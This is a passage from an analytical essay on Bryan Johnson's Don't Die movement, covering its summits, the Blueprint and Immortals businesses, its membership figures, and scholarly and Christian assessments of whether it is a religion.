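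Mikhail, writing for Fortune, was the most neutral. She heard something "sermon-like" in Johnson's speech, but treated the summit mainly as part of a growing market for health tracking that drew both fans and doubters. Dwoskin had her stem cells collected, her blood drawn and her DNA sequenced, and came away thinking that a growing group of mostly well-off people under 40 would pay for such services. Her main complaint was that Johnson didn't really address who could afford them. The head of an air-conditioning company had wanted to ask how he could get it all to make sense to his repairmen, but Johnson didn't see his hand.

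The Men's Health writer liked the people and felt guilty about a hamburger he had eaten the day before. He went home, lay in bed hungry, and got up for a snack.

Vinokour was much harsher. She called Johnson's belief system as rigid as the Mormonism he had left, and wrote that the whole project looked like a scam. Her main argument draws on the philosopher Max Horkheimer, who used the term "instrumental" for reasoning about the most efficient way to reach a goal without considering whether the goal is worth reaching. This is a fair description of the summit, where the audience saw a slide with the instruction never to let their minds decide. It is less fair to Johnson, who spends two hours at his dinners asking what people should aim for, even if he always arrives at the same answer. He left that conversation out of the event she attended.

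### The shop

Blueprint was prominent at the summits. It provided the lunch in New York and sold a $49 drink mix and a $325 test of the speed of ageing. In the morning lecture there, Mallin confessed to eating half a bag of cheese crackers, and audience members stood up and confessed to eating ice cream and cookies. "We accept you," Johnson told them. According to Vinokour, this led into a long sales pitch for Blueprint as a way to avoid having to decide what to eat.

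Johnson's business gives him a stake in what the movement teaches. The summit taught people that they can't trust how they feel and must measure themselves instead, and Johnson's company sells the measurements. He could sincerely believe this and still be a poor judge of how many tests a healthy person needs. This is a better objection than the usual charge that he invented the philosophy to sell supplements, which isn't very convincing because he was already rich and the philosophy is an odd way to market products such as olive oil.

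His plan for "Don't Die Certified" shows how closely the movement and Blueprint were tied together. Johnson announced it as a community project, but Dwoskin describes it as Blueprint's certification, and by July 2025 it was among the company's planned services. Members of the public would pay $100 each towards testing a food for toxins, and a laboratory would test it once they had raised $1,000. The manufacturer would then pay each donor $110, or $1,100 in total, for a test it hadn't asked for. A company whose product did well might pay this for the publicity, but it is hard to see why one whose product failed would.

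That month, Johnson wrote on X that Blueprint had become a "pain in the ass". Pringle (2025) reports in *Bryan Johnson is hiring a CEO for his company, Blueprint* that he complained people had started calling him a grifter when he founded the company. He said he didn't need the money, and that time spent on suppliers' mistakes kept him from making Don't Die "the fastest-growing ideology in history". He acknowledged the tension between the mission and the business, and considered selling or closing the company.

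He did neither, and instead decided to go "all in", look for a chief executive and a chief technology officer, and raise money. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2025), a record of religious movements kept at Baylor University, still reported in August that he intended to sell. In October he raised $60 million from his personal network and was running ten lines of business in parallel, according to TBPN Digest's *Bryan Johnson raises $60M for Blueprint* (2025). A new chief executive might take over dealing with suppliers, but new investors make the conflict of interest worse, because they will want the company to grow.

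### Immortals

In February 2026 Johnson launched Immortals, a health programme that cost $1 million a year and began with three clients. TBPN Digest's *Bryan Johnson launches 'Immortals'* (2026) describes an AI system, built on billions of measurements of Johnson's body, that would prescribe regimens to clients by itself. A free version was to follow, to build the world's largest collection of health data. Eight months later Johnson said he would never trust his own health to an AI.

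Immortals became a separate company alongside Blueprint. In an email to customers, Blueprint said the new company would bring nutrition, prescriptions, sleep and skin care together, and that the old products were still on sale under the Blueprint name. In October 2026, *Inside Bryan Johnson's quest to make 300 the new 70* (Mills, 2026) described Blueprint as Johnson's consumer business and Immortals as his concierge service, which costs from $75,000 to $1 million a year. Johnson told Mills he had "very complicated emotions" about the business, since he would rather just help people but needs a company to do it.

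The name Immortals doesn't fit what Johnson was saying in January 2025. In his Los Angeles keynote he said that humanity was moving away from treating death as inevitable, then asked, "Is it immortality? We don't know." That was consistent with his argument at the dinners, which needs only the claim that nobody wants to die right now. The name better suits the goal he had set himself by December, immortality by 2039, which he called a reasonable target (Fortune, 2025). But no medical treatment has yet been proven to extend human life, as Bettelheim and Owens (2026) point out in *Bryan Johnson's Rx for immortality*, so for now clients are buying close medical attention and the hope of a longer life.

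In the summer of 2026 Johnson announced that he had an incurable autoimmune disease of the stomach, and Landymore (2026), in *Bryan Johnson Spent Tens of Millions Trying Not to Die*, asked whether his regimen had failed or even contributed to the disease. According to Mills, Johnson replied that the condition had begun more than 20 years earlier and would be much worse without the regimen, and he hopes to live long enough to see AI cure it. Neither his illness nor the excellent test results that the movement advertises can show whether the regimen works, because both come from one man.

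### Counting the members

In spring 2025 Johnson wanted Don't Die to become the world's most influential ideology within 18 months. That period ended in the autumn of 2026. The available figures measure quite different things:

| What was counted | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't Die passports | about 9,000 | January 2025 | Men's Health |
| People at the Los Angeles summit | about 600, or more than 1,200 | January 2025 | Men's Health; Magzter |
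| People at the New York summit | "hundreds", or about 1,000 | February 2025 | Mikhail; Vinokour |
| People at the Miami summit | about 1,000 | March 2025 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Johnson's social media followers | 8 million | October 2026 | Mills |

The number of passports is the closest available figure to a membership count, because their holders had at least taken a pledge. Even on the higher figures, the three summits of 2025 drew a little over 3,000 people in total, with repeat attendees counted each time. None of the reporters gives a number for app users, local groups, or dinners held by anyone other than Johnson.

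Johnson's 8 million followers are evidence of his fame. Following him is free and requires no commitment, and some people surely do it for the entertainment, which he encourages by calling his online presence performance art. Blueprint's customers have at least paid for something. The company had tens of thousands of customers in July 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Blueprint hiring CEO and CTO as Bryan Johnson steps back from day-to-day* (2025), and sales of roughly $100 million a year. But customers can buy its products without having any view on Johnson's ideas about aligning superintelligence.

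WordSpike's *Bryan Johnson On What's Next After Blueprint* (2025), a summary of his interview with Vance that September, quotes Johnson as saying that a billion people could identify with Don't Die by 2030. To reach that number from 9,000 in January 2025, the movement would have to double about 17 times in five years, or once every three and a half months. In the same interview, Johnson wondered whether mass meetups were the right approach and thought influence over companies and investment funds might do more for humanity's survival. These doubts may be why the summits stopped.

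Don't Die is well known, but it is nowhere near the most influential ideology in the world. Johnson is right that influence doesn't depend on numbers alone. The Fabian Society had fewer than a thousand members in 1900, when it helped to found what became the British Labour Party. But Don't Die has produced nothing comparable so far. Its clearest influence is probably on how some people eat and sleep, and even this is hard to separate from a wider fashion for measuring one's own health, which was growing at the same time.

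By October 2026, Johnson was describing his goal differently. He told Mills that he wanted people in the 25th century to give him "a head nod" of thanks.

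## In what sense is Don't Die a religion?

Johnson was less modest with *The Telegraph* later that month. He named Jesus, the Buddha and Muhammad as religious figures who have told people how to understand death and what to do about it, and Cleave quotes him as saying, "I'm in that same lineage."

He had been working towards this for more than two years. In June 2024 he called religion the most durable form of human organisation and jokingly accepted the word "cult" for his own project. In March 2025 he announced on X that he was building a religion. BroBible quotes him as ending the thread with a prediction that people in the 25th century would admire "those of us who could overcome the noise". Two months later he told Jessica Hamzelou of *MIT Technology Review* that Don't Die was "humanity's religion". He said it would be decentralised and that believers of any faith could join without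 giving up their own.

Johnson compared himself with Jesus as a rival before he began describing him as a predecessor. *Tech Billionaire's "Never Die" Religion Meets Pope Leo's Rebuke* (Hale, 2025) quotes a 2023 post in which Johnson wrote that Jesus had had 2,000 years to beat death and "I've done more in 2 years."

In the 2026 comparison, Johnson was talking about the problem these men worked on and wasn't claiming to be divine. But two of the three would have disagreed with his answer. Jesus taught that whoever wants to save his life will lose it, and the Buddha counted the craving for continued existence among the causes of suffering. Johnson also told Cleave that this is the first opening in 2,000 years for people to rethink death. That leaves out Muhammad, who is on Johnson's own list, and Joseph Smith, who founded the church Johnson grew up in.

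### Why a religion?

Johnson presents Don't Die as a religion because of AI. According to Religion Watch, he expects "a shift toward religion in the coming years" because AI will raise "additional questions on who we are". Someone proud of being a good translator or mathematician will need another source of pride when software does the work better, and Johnson wants to have a framework ready.

The Catholic Church shares at least the concern about AI. *Pope Leo XIV Takes On Silicon Valley's Immortality Dream in Chiclayo* (Hale, 2026) notes that in May 2026 the Pope released the first papal encyclical on AI. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter, and popes don't write many. Marcus may be right that a new religion is no defence against a superintelligence, but Johnson is hardly eccentric to expect people to ask religious questions about one.

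Johnson could have started a club or a political party, but he told Hamzelou that he chose religion because it has proved, over thousands of years, "the most efficacious form to organize human efforts". This is true of well-known religions, but the sociologist Rodney Stark guessed that no more than one new religious movement in a thousand attracts 100,000 followers and lasts a century. Johnson grew up in one of the exceptions, which may have led him to overestimate a new religion's chances.

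Johnson also doesn't require members to follow his own strict regimen, though strict rules may help religions last. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in 1994 that strict churches tend to be strong because demanding rules put off people who would enjoy the company but contribute little. A member of Don't Die can take the pledge, keep their old religion and go on eating what they like.

### Apologising to the body

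Don't Die looks most like a religion in its small weekly meetings, which Johnson calls Don't Die fams. Eight to twelve people open with a ritual, recite a mantra and apologise to their bodies for something harmful they have done. Johnson compares the format to support groups such as Alcoholics Anonymous.

The apology rests on a tentative doctrine. Johnson told Hamzelou that he was "playing with" the idea that "the body is God". In most religions, a person who does wrong offends God or a neighbour. Under Johnson's doctrine, the mind wrongs the body, for example by deciding to have a third drink. Johnson concludes that the mind shouldn't be in charge, but the body can't put its needs into words, so he defers to his health algorithm. Hale quotes him as saying it is "in my best interest to let it tell me" what to eat and when to sleep.

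Members of Alcoholics Anonymous do something similar when they admit that they can't control their drinking and turn to a higher power. This has helped many people, and Johnson, who used to overeat at night, has good reason to like the approach. But people still have to interpret the measurements, which can't determine whether a slightly lower resting heart rate is worth missing a friend's birthday dinner. In practice, the doctrine moves authority from the member to the people who write the algorithm.

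The idea that the body is God also fits badly with Johnson's plans. Religion Watch reports that he wants to prepare humanity to move into what he calls "computational systems", and he has told Mills that he would consider continuing as an AI agent if his body failed. If the body were God, he should see existing without one as a catastrophe, but he treats it as a second choice.

### "Level five, become god"

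In an interview on X, Johnson ranked five levels of ambition, from lowest to highest: start a company, start a country, start a religion, "don't die" and "become god". On this scale, starting a religion is a step below "don't die". The scale is also hard to combine with the doctrine of the fam, because if the body is already God, everyone is already at the highest level.

Tara Isabella Burton, who quotes the list in an essay for the site Wisdom of Crowds, reads Don't Die as the latest version of a very old project of self-deification. She traces the project to the *Corpus Hermeticum*, a collection of texts from late antiquity in which students learn secret knowledge and are reborn with immortal bodies. The Florentine scholar Marsilio Ficino translated it in the 15th century and also wrote *On Life*, which Burton describes as equal parts magic, philosophy and self-help. Ficino believed his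 birth under Saturn had made him melancholy, and he prescribed stones, plants and other remedies to overcome his astrological fate.

The comparison with Ficino is stronger than Burton suggests, since the second of the three books of his *On Life* is about how to live long. Her remarks on snakes are less persuasive, because Johnson's emblem adapts the rattlesnake of the American "Don't Tread on Me" flag and need not come from ancient snake cults.

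Burton's most serious charge is that such knowledge has always been for an elite, who look down on the "herd". Johnson seems to want everyone to be saved, and he publishes his regimen and test results for anyone to read, which no Hermetic master would have done. But he also seems to let his customers go first. He kept his religious talk at the summits for the VIPs, and only the rich can afford Immortals.

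Burton traces the hope for godhood to Alexandria and Florence, but Johnson could have learned it at church in Utah. Latter-day Saints teach that God has a body of flesh and bone, that spirit is a finer kind of matter, and that resurrected people can become like God. Lorenzo Snow, later the church's president, put this into a couplet in 1840: as man now is, God once was, and as God now is, man may be. A reader who commented on Burton's essay points to these teachings, and also connects Johnson's talk in the Netflix film of spending several lifetimes with his son to the Mormon belief in eternal families.

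The Mormon church has a health code, the Word of Wisdom, which Joseph Smith announced in 1833. It warns against alcohol and tobacco, advises eating meat sparingly, and promises those who obey that the destroying angel will pass them by. There is some evidence that the code works. James Enstrom and Lester Breslow followed active Mormons in California for 25 years and found that the men could expect to live to about 84, roughly ten years longer than white American men in general. Part of the gap must come from the sort of people who stay active in a church, but Don't Die has no comparable figures for its followers.

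None of this proves that Johnson took his ideas from Mormonism, and he left out much of its teaching. Mormons believe that people become like God through Christ, after they die.

Mormon transhumanism is a closer match, because it gives technology a part in the work. Lincoln Cannon, the critic who thinks thriving matters more than survival, helped to found the Mormon Transhumanist Association, which describes his central idea as learning to be "compassionate creators". Cannon has known Johnson for years and could have influenced him. The commenter on Burton's essay says that Johnson was a longtime member of the association, but a comment is weak evidence. Their ideas of godhood differ in that Cannon considers compassion part of what makes a creator godlike, while Johnson's five levels don't mention it.

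### How scholars might classify it

*Don't Die: Religion, AI, and Techno-Masculinity*, a paper on the programme for the American Academy of Religion's November 2026 meeting, calls Don't Die a new religious movement. Scholars adopted that term because "cult" had become an insult, and they use it whatever they think of a group and whether or not they think its founder is sincere or right.

The paper mainly examines how religion, the AI industry and masculinity meet in Johnson. It treats him as an example of what sociologists call hybrid masculinity, in which powerful men take up habits usually associated with women or gay men and keep their power. The description fits Johnson, who promotes skin care and publishes data on his erections. The paper also finds an "ambient" conservatism in his links with Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Tucker Carlson. These links are weaker evidence, because Johnson will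 talk to almost anyone with an audience.

Whether Don't Die counts as a religion depends a lot on the definition. In 1912 the sociologist Émile Durkheim defined religion as beliefs and practices about sacred things that unite their followers in one moral community. He left out gods so that Buddhism would qualify. Don't Die treats the body as sacred and has practices that go with it. It has much less of a moral community. A fam might count as one, but a thousand people who buy tickets to the same event and then go home don't.

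Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge proposed a different test in 1985. They argued that religions promise rewards that people badly want and can't get now, and support the promise with supernatural beliefs. Johnson makes that kind of promise. He has said he wants to trade the "primitive joy" of present debauchery for a new kind of existence, which is similar to the bargain many monks make. But he rejects the supernatural beliefs. In his interview with Bari Weiss, which Mind Matters' *Podcast Guest Claims He Won’t Die, Says We’re Creating God With AI* (2025) discusses, he said that people used to have to "make up stories" about escaping death, and that now it is "technically, potentially possible". Nobody has yet shown that it is possible, so his followers also need some faith.

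Stark and Bainbridge also sorted new religious groups by what they ask of people, which is more useful here than a yes or no answer. They used "cult" as a neutral term. Members of an audience cult watch and read but hardly ever meet, a client cult provides services to customers, and a cult movement is a full organisation that tries to meet its members' religious needs. Johnson's millions of followers are an audience, and the buyers of Blueprint and Immortals are clients. Only the fams look like the beginning of a movement, and there are no figures for them.

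Don't Die also lacks many of the things that keep a religion going from one generation to the next:

- Johnson has written a novel, an audiobook and a guide for dinner hosts, but none of them is a scripture that members must accept or can use to correct him.
- There are hosts and no clergy, so nobody has the authority to settle an argument about doctrine.
- It has no afterlife, unless the AI agents count.
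- It has no settled membership. Passport holders, app users and people who simply like the slogan could all call themselves followers.

Don't Die also seems to have no funeral rites. Other religions give the bereaved something to do and tell them what has happened to the person they loved. A widow in a Don't Die fam would have only the movement's philosophy, by which her husband failed at the one thing that matters.

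### Christian critics and the Pope

Most of the religious criticism comes from Christians, and much of it calls Don't Die a substitute for faith. Salvo's *Chasing Immortality* labels it a "pseudo-religion", though it grants that Johnson's advice on exercise and sleep is good for ordinary people. *Bryan Johnson vs. Bill Furlong* (2025), from the Christian bioethics centre CBHD, contrasts Johnson with Furlong, the coal merchant in Claire Keegan's novel *Small Things Like These* who risks his family's standing to rescue a girl from a convent laundry. It calls Johnson's "bodily worship" an escape from an unjust world, and his regimen "socially isolating".

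The fams partly answer the charge of isolation, since a weekly meeting with ten other people is more company than many adults have. The comparison with Furlong is harder to answer. He does something good against his own interests, and a religion that begins with one's own survival gives people little reason to follow his example. Johnson does have rules about other people and the planet, but they are rules against killing and destroying, so Furlong could have walked past the convent without breaking them.

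Vatican officials have criticised transhumanism more generally. In May 2026, Cardinal Fernández said that transhumanists replace faith in God with faith in technology, and hope with a "superficial hope for a new product" (The Catholic Herald, 2026). He wasn't talking about Johnson, but his remark about products also fits the stalls at Don't Die Summits.

Pope Leo returned to the subject on 13 November 2026 in Chiclayo, Peru, where he had once been bishop. He told about 9,000 students that transhumanists promise an end to disease, ageing and death, and called that promise a mirage. He warned against treating science as a privilege for "millionaires seeking immortality" when whole peoples are poor and oppressed. *Pope Leo slams trans, posthumanist ideology, urges followers to embrace life* (Stevenson, 2026) also quotes him calling human limits "the very condition of human grandeur". The Pope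 named no one. Hale connects the remarks to Johnson, as he did after a papal speech in December 2025.

The objection about millionaires would disappear if the treatments became cheap, as antibiotics did, but the one about limits would remain even if everybody could have the treatments free. Johnson says he wants billions of people to benefit.

The second objection doesn't mean that the Pope is against medicine. Surgeons had removed part of his right lung for cancer only a month earlier. Catholics distinguish between curing a sick person and trying to abolish mortality, and the distinction is usually clear. But the risk of cancer rises steeply with age, so a drug that slowed ageing might also be the best cancer drug ever made, and it isn't obvious whether using it would count as medicine or as an attempt to abolish mortality.

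Johnson and the Pope both think death should be overcome, but they disagree about who can do it. National Catholic Register's *Defying Death* quotes a prayer from the Mass that thanks God for making "a remedy out of mortality itself", which means that Christians expect to reach eternal life by dying. On X, according to Gasda (2026), Johnson describes "conquering death" as humanity's greatest future achievement. Christians use much the same words at Easter.

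Cannon rejects that choice. In January 2026 he answered the Pope's December speech in an essay, *Pope Leo Flatters Sister Death*. "Sister Death" is Saint Francis's name for bodily death. As a Mormon transhumanist, Cannon thinks God's work and human technology can be the same work. His view may be the most promising one for Johnson's "humanity's religion", because it shows how a believer could join without contradiction. A Catholic who agreed with the Pope would find it much harder to join, even though Johnson says all faiths are welcome.

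### A decentralised religion with one famous man

Alcoholics Anonymous, the model for the fam, is a useful comparison for judging Johnson's claim that his religion is decentralised. Its groups run themselves, members stay anonymous in the press, and the organisation endorses no products. In 1955 its surviving founder, Bill Wilson, formally handed its leadership to a conference of members.

Don't Die centers on Bryan Johnson. He wrote its books, hosted its summits and stars in its film, and his company sold the food. Most people who have heard of the idea know it as something Johnson does. Even if he tells every group to run itself, he can still be the only person with authority over the doctrine.

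The sociologist Max Weber distinguished between prophets who deliver God's commands and those, like the Buddha, who show the way by their own example. Johnson is the second kind, and his example is the condition of his body. That makes him very difficult to replace. It also makes the religion vulnerable to bad news about his health. Buddhism didn't have this weakness, because the Buddha didn't promise to avoid death.

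A mob killed Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, in 1844, when the church was 14 years old, and several men claimed to be his successor. Most members followed Brigham Young, who led the body of twelve apostles that Smith had set up nine years earlier. Don't Die has no such body, and Johnson's death would also count against what he taught.
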